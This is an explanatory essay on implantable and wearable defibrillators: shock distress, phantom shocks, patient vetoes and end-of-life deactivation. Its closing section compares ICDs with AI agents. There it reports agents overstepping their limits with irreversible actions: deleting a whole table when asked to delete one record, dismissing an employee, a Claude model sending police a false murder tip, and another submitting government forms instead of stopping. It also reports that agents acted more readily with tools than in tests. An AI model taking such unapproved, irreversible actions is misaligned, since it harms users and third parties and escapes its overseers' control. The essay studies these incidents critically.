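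The evidence is contradictory on whether appropriate and inappropriate shocks affect patients differently. Sears and colleagues write in their abstract that anxiety rose after both, but their results show a rise three times as large after appropriate shocks. One reason could be that patients with appropriate shocks had more of them, about 2.9 episodes each compared with 1.6. Another could be that these patients learned they had nearly died from their heart condition.

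*Health-related quality of life in hypertrophic cardiomyopathy patients with implantable defibrillators* found that patients whose device had treated a real arrhythmia reported better mental health than those who had never had one. Inappropriate shocks were associated with slightly worse mental health. *Health-related quality of life in patients with implantable cardioverter defibrillators in Sweden* found no difference. The number of shocks therefore seems a better guide to distress than whether a doctor later judges them appropriate.

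Fewer inappropriate shocks should ease patients' fear but won't remove it. Sears said in the lecture that only 4–6% of patients can now expect a shock in a given year, yet many are still afraid. Ghezzi and colleagues cite an estimate that 70% of ICD patients with poor mental health receive no treatment. They recommend making screening and therapy part of routine care, and cite evidence that psychological treatment helps patients more when it includes their partners. Simply talking to a doctor soon after a shock may also help. One of the Swedish patients felt immediate relief after speaking to the device doctor the same day.

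### Phantom shocks

A phantom shock is one that a patient feels when the device has not delivered a shock. Doctors first documented phantom shocks in 1992, and estimates of the share of patients who feel them range from 2% to 25.5%, according to *New Diseases Related to Cardiac Implantable Electronic Devices (CIEDs)*. The figure in Amsterdam was 4%.

Ooi and colleagues describe a Canadian interview study of nine men who had phantom shocks. One felt a punch in the middle of his chest. The men were alarmed and confused, and some began to mistrust the device. On questionnaires, the nine men showed more depression and post-traumatic stress than eight men who had received real shocks.

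The cause of phantom shocks is uncertain, but a real shock seems to make them much more likely. Galo's *Understanding Phantom Shocks in Implantable Cardioverter-Defibrillator Recipients* cites an odds ratio of 59 for people who had already had an appropriate shock, with an interval from 17 to 205. Patients with phantom shocks were also more anxious. Perhaps they have learned to watch their bodies for signs of another shock and mistake an ordinary twinge for one.

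Some of the shocks patients report may be vibrations, which certain ICDs use to warn of a fault. Magnusson and colleagues found that patients sometimes confused the two. A patient who thinks they have felt a shock should still have the device checked. Its stored record can usually show whether it fired, and a real alert may mean that a lead is failing.

### Acceptance, and who is missing from the surveys

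Most recipients say they are glad to have the device. In a survey of 109 patients in Prague, summarised by Ooi and colleagues, 91% felt safer with it. All 26 of the Swedish patients felt secure and grateful, and they called the device a "life-saver" or a "fire extinguisher". None regretted the implant, not even those who had received several inappropriate shocks.

These surveys leave out people who refused an ICD and people who died with one. Long studies also lose patients. One that Ooi and colleagues include began with 70 people, had 41 left after four years, and reported that mental health had improved. If the sickest and most distressed people dropped out, their absence accounts for some of that improvement.

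The Swedish interviews are less open to this objection, because the researchers found patients through a national register and everyone they booked came to the appointment. They also chose patients with a wide range of experiences, including shocks. But many people with this inherited disease have lost a relative to sudden death, which makes the device easier to accept. One man whose father had died young said everybody should have a defibrillator.

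Patients can be grateful for the device and still reluctant to have it. In a US study of three women who had never had a shock, the themes included both "If it keeps me alive, it's worth it" and "I'd rather not have it". The 18 patients in 100 who had considered switching the device off also show that not everyone accepts it.

When the battery runs down, patients have to decide whether they want another device, and that decision is a better test of their satisfaction. Ooi and colleagues describe a Swedish study that asked 37 patients about it. Many saw replacement as a necessity or simply followed their doctor's advice, while a few thought about it and had doubts, for instance because their device had never fired. A high replacement rate would therefore be weaker evidence of satisfaction than it seems.

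### What patients understood when they agreed

Many patients seem to have agreed to an ICD without understanding much about how it can go wrong. Few of the primary-prevention patients in the Swedish interviews could explain which risks had qualified them for one, and some thought they had received too little information before the operation. Only a few knew that a magnet can temporarily stop the shocks. This was common knowledge among patients who had received inappropriate shocks, some of whom carried a magnet, but they had apparently learned about it only after they needed it.

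Patients may know even less about missed shocks. Some of the 37 patients who were asked about battery replacement believed that the device protected them from all causes of death. Someone who believes this can't have weighed the chance that the device will miss ventricular fibrillation, or that they will die of heart failure even though it works.

Patients also understood little about having the device switched off later. In the Prague survey, only 7% had discussed this with a doctor, and 46% had never thought about switching off the device at the end of life. Some patients in the battery study thought switching it off would kill them at once or amount to euthanasia.

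Doctors are only partly responsible for these gaps. In Prague, 40% of patients wanted more information about deactivation, but 26% refused it. Patients also forget what they are told. The Swedish interviews took place an average of almost seven years after the implant, so they show what patients remembered, which may be much less than doctors had told them.

Poor information may add to the distress. Galo cites a study in which 22% of patients with phantom shocks felt they had been told too little before the implant, compared with 5% of other patients. However, anxious people may be more likely to look back and feel they were badly informed.

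### Trust before and after a shock

A patient's confidence is good evidence that the device is reliable only if the patient would be less confident in an unreliable one, and most patients would not be. The ten-year figures from the US Medtronic database imply that between 48% and 67% of patients had never had a shock of either kind. These patients would feel just as safe with a calcified lead that could no longer stop VF. The Prague patients had carried their devices for less than two years on average, so most of the 91% who felt safer had probably never had a shock.

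Even a shock can mislead patients about how much to trust the device. After an inappropriate shock, a Swedish woman said, "You know that it actually works." She was right that the generator could charge and the lead could carry the current, but the device had also just misclassified her heart rhythm, which is a reason to trust its decisions less. Phantom shocks can cause the opposite error by leading people to distrust a device that has worked correctly.

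Another Swedish patient had more reason to distrust her device. Her Sprint Fidelis lead had broken and caused several inappropriate shocks, and she had also had an infection. She considered replacing the implant with an external defibrillator but decided against it. She said, "I can never relax … and be a human being again," but she valued the times the device had treated a real arrhythmia.

One patient's experience cannot show how recalls affect trust in general, and her device had failed as well as being recalled. Patients' behavior after a warning gives a rough indication of that effect. When Medtronic announced in 2005 that up to 1.5% of one group of batteries might drain too fast, 15% of patients had a replacement within months. That suggests a sharp loss of confidence, though possibly among doctors rather than patients.

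Patients who want to check their own device depend on the clinic and the manufacturer, because home monitors send the recordings to the manufacturer's network for doctors to read. Hugo Campos, an American with an ICD, has campaigned for patients to get this data directly. With it, someone who felt a jolt at night could find out whether the device had fired, and perhaps what they had been doing when an arrhythmia began. The main objections are that untrained people may misread the recordings and that extra radio contact could drain the battery or weaken security.

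In October 2015, the US Librarian of Congress allowed patients to bypass digital locks to read data from their own implants. The exemption covers only passive listening to signals that the device or its home monitor already sends, which largely addresses the objection that reading the data would drain the battery. It does not require manufacturers to give patients the data.

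## Who can delay, stop or switch off a shock

A patient who feels well when an ICD starts to charge usually has no way to stop the shock in time. Some other defibrillators have given the patient or a bystander more control, and the results help show when a human veto is useful.

### The vest and its two buttons

A wearable defibrillator is a vest with electrodes. Doctors prescribe it for weeks or months, mostly to people whose hearts have recently weakened and may recover enough to make an implant unnecessary. When the vest detects a dangerous rhythm, it sounds an alarm, and a wearer who is awake can hold down two buttons to postpone the shock. A wearer who faints lets go of the buttons, and the vest can deliver the shock. At the nine hospitals in *No beneficial use of the wearable cardioverter defibrillator*, doctors allowed 25 seconds for a response in the ventricular fibrillation zone,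 which started at 200 to 220 beats per minute.

The only randomised trial of the vest is VEST, which Olgin, Pletcher and colleagues (2018) reported in *Wearable Cardioverter-Defibrillator after Myocardial Infarction*. It enrolled 2,302 people with badly weakened hearts within a week of their leaving hospital after a heart attack. For three months, 1,524 had a vest as well as the usual drugs, and 778 had the drugs alone. Zoll, which makes the vest, paid for much of the trial.

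The vests sounded 57,451 alarms, or about one for every 31 hours of wear. Half lasted seven seconds or less, which is too short for a shock. Only 29 people in the vest group received a shock.

Three observational studies give similar figures for shocks. Veltmann, Winter and colleagues (2020) followed 781 German patients in the WEARIT-II-EUROPE registry, as reported in *Protected risk stratification with the wearable cardioverter-defibrillator*. HF-OPT, reported in *Therapy duration and improvement of ventricular function in de novo heart failure*, had 1,300 patients. The largest, SCD-PROTECT, covered 19,598 Germans, according to *Wearing Protection or Wearing Assumptions*.

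| Study | Wearers | Received a needed shock | Received a wrong shock | Held off a shock with the buttons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VEST | 1,524 | 20 (1.3%) | 9 (0.6%) | 69 (4.5%) |
| WEARIT-II-EUROPE | 781 | 10 (1.3%) | 2 (0.3%) | 22 (2.8%) |
| HF-OPT | 1,300 | 7 (0.5%) | 9 (0.7%) | at least 17 (1.3%) |
| SCD-PROTECT | 19,598 | 1.3% | 105 (0.5%) | not given |

The share of wearers who get an inappropriate shock is small mainly because people wear the vest for a short time. In VEST, nine people had an inappropriate shock in about 200 years of total wear, or 4.5 per 100 years. That is close to the 4% of US patients who had one in their first year with a Medtronic ICD. But electrodes on the skin pick up more interference than a lead inside the heart, so the vest would probably give many more inappropriate shocks without the buttons.

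WEARIT-II-EUROPE gives the best idea of what the buttons prevent. Patients used them in 47 episodes, and in 23 of these the rhythm was supraventricular, so a shock would have been wrong. The vest delivered only two wrong shocks in the whole registry, so wearers may have prevented more than nine in ten of the wrong shocks that would otherwise have occurred.

The other 24 episodes were real VT that lasted more than 30 seconds. Veltmann and colleagues concluded that the patients tolerated these rhythms, which then stopped by themselves within minutes. Two people died during the period of vest use, neither from an arrhythmia. In HF-OPT, 17 of the 24 patients with sustained VT or VF held off the shock. This fits MADIT-RIT's finding that many episodes a defibrillator correctly identifies as VT don't need treatment.

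A wearer who can press a button is conscious, so enough blood is reaching the brain. The vest, like an ICD, has no other direct measure of this. But the rhythm can still become dangerous. Of the 69 people in VEST who held off a shock, three had a needed shock within a few minutes and died, and another died 12 hours after a needed shock. The delay may have contributed to these deaths, but the people might have died anyway. Pressing the buttons also doesn't show that the wearer is conscious if a frightened relative is holding them down for someone who has fainted.

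### The vest left in a drawer

VEST did not show that the vest prevents deaths from arrhythmia. Such deaths occurred in 1.6% of the vest group and 2.4% of the control group, a difference that chance could explain (relative risk 0.67, 95% interval 0.37 to 1.21). Deaths from any cause occurred in 3.1% and 4.9% (relative risk 0.64, 95% interval 0.43 to 0.98). Olgin and colleagues think this second difference was probably due to chance, because it was one of several comparisons.

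The most likely reason for the weak result is that many people were not wearing the vest when they died. Only 12 of the 48 people who died in the vest group were wearing it, including nine of the 25 whose deaths the trial's experts attributed to arrhythmia. Four of those nine had received shocks that worked, but their arrhythmias came back or their hearts failed. The vest recorded no fast ventricular rhythm in the other five.

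The median wear time of 18 hours a day is misleading because days after a person gave up the vest are counted as zero hours. According to *Wearing Protection or Wearing Assumptions*, those who kept using the vest wore it for about 23 hours a day. Most of the lost protection came from people who stopped altogether. Even diligent wearers have gaps in protection. *Should LifeVest Be Worn During Shower* describes a man who went into ventricular fibrillation in the shower, where patients may take the vest off.

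Comparing death rates on days with and without the vest doesn't reliably show how much it helps, because the sickest people probably took it off, for instance when they went into hospital. Per 100 months, there were 0.37 arrhythmic deaths with the vest on and 0.86 with it off. Subtracting these from the rates for all deaths, 0.50 and 1.91, leaves 0.13 and 1.05 for other deaths. The difference is larger for these deaths, even though a defibrillator can't prevent them.

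Alarms may lead some people to stop wearing the vest. About one wearer in ten had more than 100 alarms in three months. In *False Alarms in Wearable Cardioverter Defibrillators*, ten patients stopped early, two of them because of false alarms. However, patients with more false readings did not wear the vest for fewer hours a day. Itching, rashes and poor sleep may matter more. Taking the vest off is much less selective than using the buttons, because it blocks every shock, including the needed ones.

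### Atrial defibrillators that patients triggered

Atrial fibrillation seldom kills quickly, so there is time to choose when to treat it. In 1995, doctors first implanted a device that could end it with a small shock inside the heart. The device, InControl's Metrix, had shock electrodes in and near the atria and a lead in the ventricle for timing, but it could not treat ventricular fibrillation.

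Relias Media's *The Atrioverter* summarises the first long-term study of the device, which Wellens and colleagues published in 1998. Fifty-one patients had an implant, and 41 of them had 227 episodes of atrial fibrillation between them over about nine months. The device ended 96% of these episodes. The fibrillation soon returned in 62 episodes, and if those count as failures, the success rate falls to 86%.

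For safety, patients in that study at first had to go to a doctor for each shock. Later, those who had done well could trigger shocks themselves. The device could also deliver shocks automatically, but the cardiologist John DiMarco wrote in a commentary that most patients preferred to choose a convenient time. They said that feeling more in control was a major advantage.

Benton (2002), in *Atrial Defibrillation*, describes how this worked with a Medtronic successor that also treated ventricular rhythms. The patient carried an activator the size of a keychain and pressed a blue button marked with a question mark to check whether the heart was in an atrial arrhythmia. If it was, the patient could press a red button to have a shock. Benton's clinic asked patients to plan where they would sit and who would be with them, and offered a recliner and a nurse for the first attempt.

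The patient decided whether and when to have a shock, but the device controlled the exact moment. To avoid causing VF, the Metrix fired only on a beat that came more than half a second after the one before. This division of the work is sensible because patients know how bad they feel and whether they are about to drive, but no human could time a shock to within a few hundredths of a second.

Letting the patient choose also avoids treating episodes the patient doesn't notice. El Khoury and Bhakta, in *Is An Atrial Defibrillator Still An Option*, report that people may spend up to ten times as long in atrial fibrillation without symptoms as with them. A fully automatic device could shock someone who felt well.

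*Initial Clinical Experience With Ambulatory Use of an Implantable Atrial Defibrillator* (2000), the main study of home use, reports that 48 of 105 patients moved on to treating themselves after three months of testing. They treated 275 episodes, almost six each, with a success rate of 90% and an average of 1.6 shocks per episode. They rated the discomfort of a successful treatment at 5.2 out of 10.

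Pain was the main obstacle. El Khoury and Bhakta report that most patients found shocks of 3 joules or more intolerable. Three joules is about a tenth of what a ventricular device may deliver. In one study, more than 80% said they would accept a shock once a month, but only about 45% would accept one a week. Some patients took a sedative first. Others had the device fire automatically at night, though not all of them were asleep when it did.

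Atrial defibrillators disappeared for several reasons. *Non-pharmacological Treatment of Atrial Fibrillation* reports that the Metrix left the market because another company bought its maker, and the new owner preferred devices that could also treat ventricular arrhythmias. Catheter ablation, which destroys the tissue that sets off the fibrillation, then became widely available, and drugs improved. An implant carries a risk of infection and other complications, which is hard to justify when other treatments exist.

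*Towards Low Energy Atrial Defibrillation* blames both the pain of the shocks and the effect of automatic operation on patients' lives. The second explanation is less convincing, because patients could trigger the shocks themselves and most preferred to. Patients' quality of life improved with the device, and most said they would have it again. Giving them control seems to have made the shocks more acceptable, but it could not make the device better than ablation.

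### Public defibrillators with and without a button

The defibrillators on the walls of stations and offices analyse the heart rhythm themselves. If a semi-automatic model detects a rhythm that needs a shock, it charges and tells the rescuer to press a button. A fully automatic model warns everyone to stand clear and then delivers the shock.

The rescuer can prevent a shock by not pressing the button but can't force one, because the machine won't fire if it finds no rhythm to treat. Most rescuers are far worse than the software at judging heart rhythms, but they can see whether somebody is still touching the patient. That is a good reason for the machine to wait for them, provided they don't hesitate for long. According to the Dutch figures on delayed shocks, a five-second wait does the patient little harm, but the patient could die if the rescuer is too frightened to press the button. A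 fully automatic model avoids that second danger but relies on bystanders to obey the warning.

### When asking helps

The formula for shocking or waiting can be extended to a device that first gives someone a chance to stop the shock and fires if nobody does. As before, p is the chance that the rhythm is deadly, C_wrong and C_missed are the harms from the two mistakes, and d is the risk added by waiting. Let h be the chance that the person stops a needless shock, and m the chance that they stop a needed one. Asking is better than firing at once when

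(1 − p) × h × C_wrong > p × (d + m) × C_missed.

The left side is the harm the person prevents by vetoing needless shocks, and the right side is the harm from delay and mistaken vetoes.

So there must be enough time to keep d small. Someone must be able to answer, because otherwise h is zero. That person must also stop needless shocks much more often than needed ones.

To see why information matters, suppose that the person presses the button at random, so that h equals m. Even if waiting costs nothing, h then cancels out and leaves

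(1 − p) × C_wrong > p × C_missed.

If the device has good reason to shock, a random veto can only make things worse, however much time there is to use it. A random veto could help only if the device should not shock at all.

The atrial defibrillator easily meets all the conditions. Delay does little harm, the patient is awake, and only the patient knows how bad the symptoms are. The case for the vest is less clear. In WEARIT-II-EUROPE, it correctly shocked 13 episodes, and wearers held off 47 shocks that seem to have been needless. If the Dutch slope applies from the first second, a 25-second wait reduces the chance of rescue by 2.5%, so 13 such waits do about as much harm as a third of a missed shock. Asking the wearer before each shock is then worthwhile unless a missed shock is more than about 145 times as bad as a needless one.

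Some patients would put the ratio higher than that. But the first seconds probably matter less than the slope implies. If the wait reduced survival by only 0.5%, asking would be worthwhile up to a ratio of about 720. The estimate also assumes that no wearer held off a needed shock, which may not have been true in VEST.

Standard ICDs have no such button, although the case for one looks better in some ways. Charging takes about ten seconds, so an alarm when it starts would give the patient some time to respond without delaying the shock. Many inappropriate shocks hit people who are awake and could press a button, including those whose device wrongly detects VF because of a broken lead, whereas someone in real VF would soon be unable to press it.

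There are also good reasons to leave the button out. The patient would have to keep a control within reach for years, including at night, and would hear an alarm for every charge that the device later cancelled itself. A radio signal that can block a shock is a security risk. A person who dreads shocks might hold one off during a VT that was about to turn into VF. Nobody can tell from the vest studies whether these problems would outweigh the button's benefits, because few people wear a vest for more than a few months.

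### Magnets, reprogramming and the limit on shocks

On most ICDs, a strong magnet held over the generator stops the device from responding to fast rhythms but leaves on its pacing for slow heartbeats. Removing the magnet makes shocks available again. A magnet can therefore stop a run of shocks caused by a broken lead while the patient is on the way to hospital.

The magnet is a cruder tool than the vest's buttons, because it blocks all shocks, needed or not, while it is in place. A patient who faints while holding it by hand will probably drop it, which lets the device respond, but a taped magnet leaves the patient unprotected until someone removes it. Taping is useful for a dying person who wants no more shocks. Joanne Lynn, a doctor who specialises in care of the elderly, suggests taping a magnet over the device until staff can arrange to switch it off properly, according to Relias Media's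 *Experts*.

Reprogramming is the lasting way to switch off the shocks. A doctor or technician places a programmer near the device and turns off treatment for fast heart rhythms, usually within minutes and without surgery. Pacing can stay on. The same programmer can turn the shocks back on if the patient changes their mind.

The third limit, which works without anyone present, is on the number of shocks an ICD can deliver in one episode, typically six to eight. This keeps a device that has misread the rhythm from firing until its battery is empty. But the limit counts needed and needless shocks alike. In the man in Dublin whose lead broke, the device had used three of its six shocks on noise. In the Brazilian case, only the sixth shock ended the VF. If the device counted all six as one episode, a limit of five would have left the patient in VF.

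A better limit would depend on why the earlier shocks failed. If a second signal shows that the heart is beating normally, even two shocks are too many. If it shows ventricular fibrillation, the patient will soon die unless a shock works, so there is no point in stopping after six to save the battery, although another shock may have little chance of working by then.

### How often dying patients are shocked

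Most people with an ICD eventually die of something a shock can't cure. The heart may go into VT or VF repeatedly as it fails or as the body's chemistry changes, and the device will treat each episode unless someone has switched it off.

Estimates of how many patients receive shocks near death vary widely. *Implantable cardioverter defibrillator deactivation and advance care planning* cites evidence that up to 33% of patients who die non-suddenly with an active device receive shocks in their last 24 hours. *Implantable cardioverter defibrillators at the end of life* cites a Dutch study in which 9% of patients had shocks in their last month. The lower figure covers a longer period, so the two groups must have differed in other ways. In the Dutch study, 42% of patients had their device switched off before death, which would have prevented some shocks. Relatives may also not report every shock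 at home.

The best evidence on dangerous rhythms near death comes from a Swedish centre that removed and read the devices of patients who had died. It found that 35% of the patients had VT in their last hour of life. But 82% had received the device for secondary prevention, so the figure is probably too high for most people who get a defibrillator now.

The newest and largest set of records on deactivation comes from Leiden in the Netherlands. *Shifting paradigms in ICD tachytherapy deactivation in the final phase of life* (al Jaff, Egorova and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 1,606 ICD patients who died between 2006 and 2022. Staff had switched off the shocks for 42% of them. Excluding sudden deaths, which nobody could have planned for, raises the share only to 45%.

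The rate rose from 7% in 2006 to 59% in 2022. It grew by about five percentage points a year until 2014, perhaps helped by European and American guidance in 2010 and a Dutch guideline in 2013, but did not clearly increase after that.

| When staff switched off the shocks | Patients | Share of deactivations |
|---|---|---|
| More than a month before death | 176 | 26% |
| In the last month, before the last day | 274 | 41% |
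| On the last day of life | 221 | 33% |

Switching off a defibrillator on the patient's last day of life may be too late to prevent painful shocks. It also leaves little time to ask the patient, who may no longer be able to answer.

Staff switched off the device more often in patients who died of cancer (59%) than in those who died of heart failure (45%). Cancer usually follows a more predictable course, whereas someone with heart failure may nearly die and recover several times. *Deactivation of implantable cardioverter defibrillator in Japanese patients with end‐stage heart failure* (Nakazawa, Suzuki and colleagues, 2020) reports that only 12 of 51 such patients (24%) had theirs switched off.

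Doctors have earlier opportunities to raise the subject. In Leiden, 173 patients (11%) had an operation in their last year of life to replace the device. Whoever discussed that operation with them could also have asked whether they still wanted the shocks. Al Jaff and colleagues suggest that a hospital stay for heart failure is another good moment, since about one in six of these patients die within 30 days of admission.

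Conversations about deactivation are still uncommon. In a 2004 study, 27% of patients had discussed it with a professional, compared with 35% in the Dutch study from 2018. In the Dutch study, 42% of patients had the device switched off. If both Dutch figures cover the same people, staff switched off some devices without a recorded conversation with the patient, perhaps after speaking to the family.

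Doctors and patients both find reasons to put off deciding whether to switch off a defibrillator. Doctors lack time and find it hard to predict when someone will die. Patients often overestimate how much the device prolongs life, and many understood little about switching it off when they agreed to have it. In one study cited by al Jaff and colleagues, about 40% of patients said their religious beliefs mattered to the decision.

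### The right to refuse

The ethical argument for deactivation grew out of a case about a ventilator. In 1975, the parents of Karen Ann Quinlan, a 21-year-old in a permanent vegetative state, asked a New Jersey hospital to turn off her ventilator. An administrator answered, "In this hospital we don't kill people." At the time, the American Medical Association held that doctors could decline to start a ventilator but could not stop one to let a patient die. The state's supreme court rejected that distinction and allowed the withdrawal.

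The Hospitalist's *The ethics of ICDs* cites a 1987 conclusion by the Hastings Center, a bioethics institute, that there is no morally important difference between stopping a life-sustaining treatment and not starting it. Under this principle, a patient who may refuse an ICD may also have it switched off later. The principle also makes it easier to try a treatment, because nobody has to fear being unable to stop it.

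It is now the professional consensus that a defibrillator may be deactivated at the end of life. The Heart Rhythm Society and its European counterpart both issued statements supporting this in 2010. Ethicists regard deactivation as allowing the patient to die of the underlying disease, not as killing, and the law generally accepts this distinction.

The argument is easier to accept for an ICD's shocks than for a pacemaker. Switching off the shocks changes nothing unless a dangerous rhythm occurs, whereas a patient who depends completely on pacing may die within minutes of losing it. Much of the resistance concerns pacing. At the University of Michigan, a man was dying of lung cancer and staff refused to turn off his pacemaker because they thought doing so would be euthanasia. His family's distress led the hospital to write a policy, but reaching agreement with heart-rhythm specialists who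 objected took about a year.

Some clinicians argue, mostly about pumps that take over the work of the heart, that an implanted device becomes part of the patient, as a transplanted organ does. Daniel Sulmasy, a doctor and ethicist, replies that a device does not grow or interact with the body as an organ does, runs on outside energy, and remains under the control of the medical team. His argument applies well to an ICD, which a doctor can reprogram from outside the body.

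A doctor who objects to deactivating a defibrillator doesn't have to do it. The Mayo Clinic transfers the patient to a colleague who is willing. If the transfer is quick, this respects the doctor's conscience without letting the doctor block the deactivation. Even an hour's delay is a serious failure for a patient who is receiving shocks.

The consensus is harder to apply when the patient is not dying. *The Curious Case of the De-ICD* (2016) describes a man who asked to have his ICD removed. It had saved his life at least twice, and his doctors told him that without it he would almost certainly have a potentially lethal cardiac event within two years. They judged him competent to decide. The hospital's ethics consultants nevertheless argued with him for more than eight months but failed to change his mind. They later described their approach as paternalistic and at times aggressive.

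The consultants had good reason to make sure that he understood the forecast and that his wish was stable. A mistaken decision could have killed him, and a few weeks' delay might have revealed a treatable cause of his wish, such as depression or fear of another shock. But the later months seem to have added little once he had shown that he understood. His request also went beyond refusing treatment, because removing the device requires an operation that a surgeon could reasonably decline to perform. Switching off the shocks would have respected his refusal without surgery, and he could have had them turned back on.

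## How far the record applies to AI agents

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks by operating other programs, such as by running code, editing files or sending messages. Like an ICD, an agent can act without prior approval, and some of its actions cannot be undone. *Closed‐Loop AI Systems for Arrhythmia Management* (AbuBaha, Barqawi and colleagues, 2026) is probably the closest published comparison. It draws lessons from ICD trials for future AI that would treat heart rhythms. Applying the record to agents that handle email and databases is a bigger step than applying it to another heart treatment.

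| | ICD | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Possible actions | Wait, pace or shock | Almost anything a computer user can do |
| What it reads | A few electrical signals from the heart | Instructions, files, web pages and other text or images |
| Time to ask | Seconds in VF, with the patient unconscious | Often minutes or hours, with the user reachable |
| Behaviour after release | Fixed rules that a doctor can adjust | Learned behaviour that can change with the wording of a request |
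| Counting errors | Experts can judge a stored heart tracing | Depends on what the user wanted |
| Usual irreversible error | Failing to act | Acting |

### Actions, rules and errors

An ICD has so few options that engineers and doctors can decide in advance what it should do at every heart rate. Nobody can do this for an agent that combines programs in new ways. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) describes agents that manage files and complete tasks across several applications, and warns that less oversight leaves more room for them to misread what users intend.

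*Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) cites two such failures from a catalogue by Microsoft's AI Red Team, which looks for weaknesses in AI systems. In one, a user asks an agent to delete a single record, and it deletes the whole database table. In the other, a user asks for advice on managing an underperforming employee, and the agent dismisses the employee. An ICD can fire at the wrong time, but it can't take an action its designers never considered.

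An ICD with the same settings also responds in the same way to the same signals, so Abbott's researchers could replay more than half a million recordings to see what a new feature would have changed. Agents are less consistent. In *DelegationBench*, Pochampally (2026) gave ten models the same decisions five times each. Depending on the model, all five answers matched in 53% to 94% of scenarios. Putting the question in a different but equivalent format changed how often one model chose to act by up to 52.5 percentage points. A good test result is therefore weaker evidence about an agent than about an ICD, and it may no longer apply when the company replaces the model.

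An agent's errors are also harder to count. Two experts reading a heart tracing usually agree on whether the patient was in VT. But whether an agent was wrong to delete a file depends on what the user wanted, and outsiders disagree about that. When three computer-science students labelled the 156 DelegationBench scenarios, all three chose the same response in only 79.

Records of agents' work can be incomplete in a different way from ICD records, in which survivor bias hides many missed shocks. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) explains that the company can see each action its customers' agents request but can't reliably link the actions into whole tasks. A harmless-looking step may belong to a harmful sequence. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian write that an agent usually leaves no record of the assumption it made when it decided to go ahead.

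### Acting is usually the irreversible error

An ICD shocks a patient in VF without asking because failing to shock is usually the irreversible error. For an agent tidying a folder, a wrong deletion is harder to undo than a needless delay. A permanently deleted file may be gone for good, whereas the user can still delete a file later if the agent leaves it alone. If a wrong deletion is 99 times as bad as a needless delay, the formula that gave the ICD a threshold close to zero gives the agent a threshold of 99%, so it should delete the file only if it is more than 99% sure that the user wants it gone.

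An agent can usually also ask the user before it acts, though most questions are unnecessary if the action is reversible. Suppose that answering a question takes the user one minute and wrongly deleting a file destroys ten hours of work. If the user will answer correctly and the delay does no harm, the agent should ask whenever the chance of a mistake exceeds one in 600. If the agent instead moves the file to a Trash folder, from which the user can restore it in two minutes, it should ask only if the chance exceeds one in two.

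The two also need different defaults for when nobody answers. A wearable defibrillator delivers a shock if the wearer doesn't press the buttons, because the wearer has probably fainted. An agent that asks before deleting a file and gets no answer should leave the file alone and work on something else, because the user is probably busy.

The non-committed shock, which an ICD prepares but can still cancel, is a good model for agents. An agent can write an email or fill in a payment form and stop before sending or submitting it.

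Some agents do face the ICD's problem. One that guards a computer network may have only seconds to cut off an intruder, and waiting for someone to wake up could allow irreversible harm. Anthropic's study found a small group of actions in which agents responded to fire emergencies. It can make sense for such an agent to act before a person responds, especially if the action is easy to reverse, such as disconnecting a computer instead of wiping it.

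### A false tip about a murder

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the model's task was to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One of the pages was on a police site. *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Anderson, 2026) reports that the model filled in a form there, indicating that it might have information about a murder listed on the site.

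Nobody could withdraw the tip once the model had submitted it. It ended up marked as spam, so it probably did little harm. But the reasons that justify letting an ICD act without permission did not apply to the model. Nobody was in danger, and a delay would have done almost no harm.

The mistake also took a long time to come to light. Anthropic notified the police on 7 October, 81 days after the tip, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). A patient who is awake, by contrast, knows about a wrong shock at once.

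Anderson describes a separate incident in which an Anthropic model submitted forms to a government website instead of stopping first. If the model had been told to stop, the instruction was not enough to prevent the submission. A block outside the model, such as one that keeps it from submitting forms on live websites, would not depend on the model's judgement.

### How many actions are irreversible

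Anthropic's study is the best available evidence on how often AI agents do things that can't be undone. It analysed 998,481 randomly chosen tool calls from late 2025 and early 2026. A tool call is a single use of a program by an agent. Only 0.8% of the calls appeared to be irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer. A human seemed to be involved in some way in 73% of calls, and 80% came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions.

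The 0.8% is a share of actions, not of tasks. If irreversible actions were spread evenly, a task with 50 tool calls would have about a one in three chance of including at least one. They are surely not spread evenly, since an agent that writes to customers will send many emails and one that edits code may send none. Still, a small share of actions can affect a large share of tasks. An ICD also takes consequential actions only rarely.

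The figure for human involvement is probably too high. Claude classified the calls, and researchers who checked its work found that it sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. The headline figures also don't show how often a person was involved in the irreversible actions. If people were involved in those as often as in the rest, at least about 2,100 of the million calls were irreversible and had nobody involved. Some of those may have been tests with no real effects, which the study couldn't distinguish from real use.

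People took part in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex ones. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, new users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Manual approval of each action is the default, so many users switch it off as they gain experience.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic interprets this as evidence that experienced users still supervise the agent, and argues that requiring approval of every action would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. This argument is persuasive for programming, where people can test a change and reverse it, but much less so for irreversible actions, because interrupting an agent after it has sent an email cannot unsend the email.

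The agent can also stop on its own. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. However, only 11% of its stops were to get approval before an action. The most common reason, at 35%, was to offer a choice between approaches.

### Whether agents ask when they should

DelegationBench tests whether models can tell when to act and when to ask. Each scenario contains an instruction, some context and one proposed action. The model can act, ask for permission, request a missing fact or refuse. The core of the test is 48 matched pairs, and the two scenarios in each pair are meant to differ in one feature: whether the user requested the action, how much is at stake, whether the action can be undone, or who will see the result.

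When the action was irreversible, the share of trials in which a model chose to act fell by 17 to 63 percentage points, depending on the model. These figures are rough because 13 of the 24 pairs on stakes and reversibility also differed in some other way. In cases where most of the student labellers would have held back, the most cautious model still acted 20% of the time and the least cautious 59%.

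The most worrying result comes from a second experiment, in which the models carried out 48 of the scenarios with simulated tools. They could always ask the user a question, but every model did so less often than when judging a proposed action. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite chose to ask in 47.5% of its judgements and in 4.2% of the tasks. Pochampally can't say why, because the second experiment also hid the proposed action and never mentioned permission.

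Several ICDs that missed ventricular fibrillation in use had detected it promptly in a test. Similarly, an AI agent that gives cautious answers in a questionnaire may behave differently once it has the tools to act.

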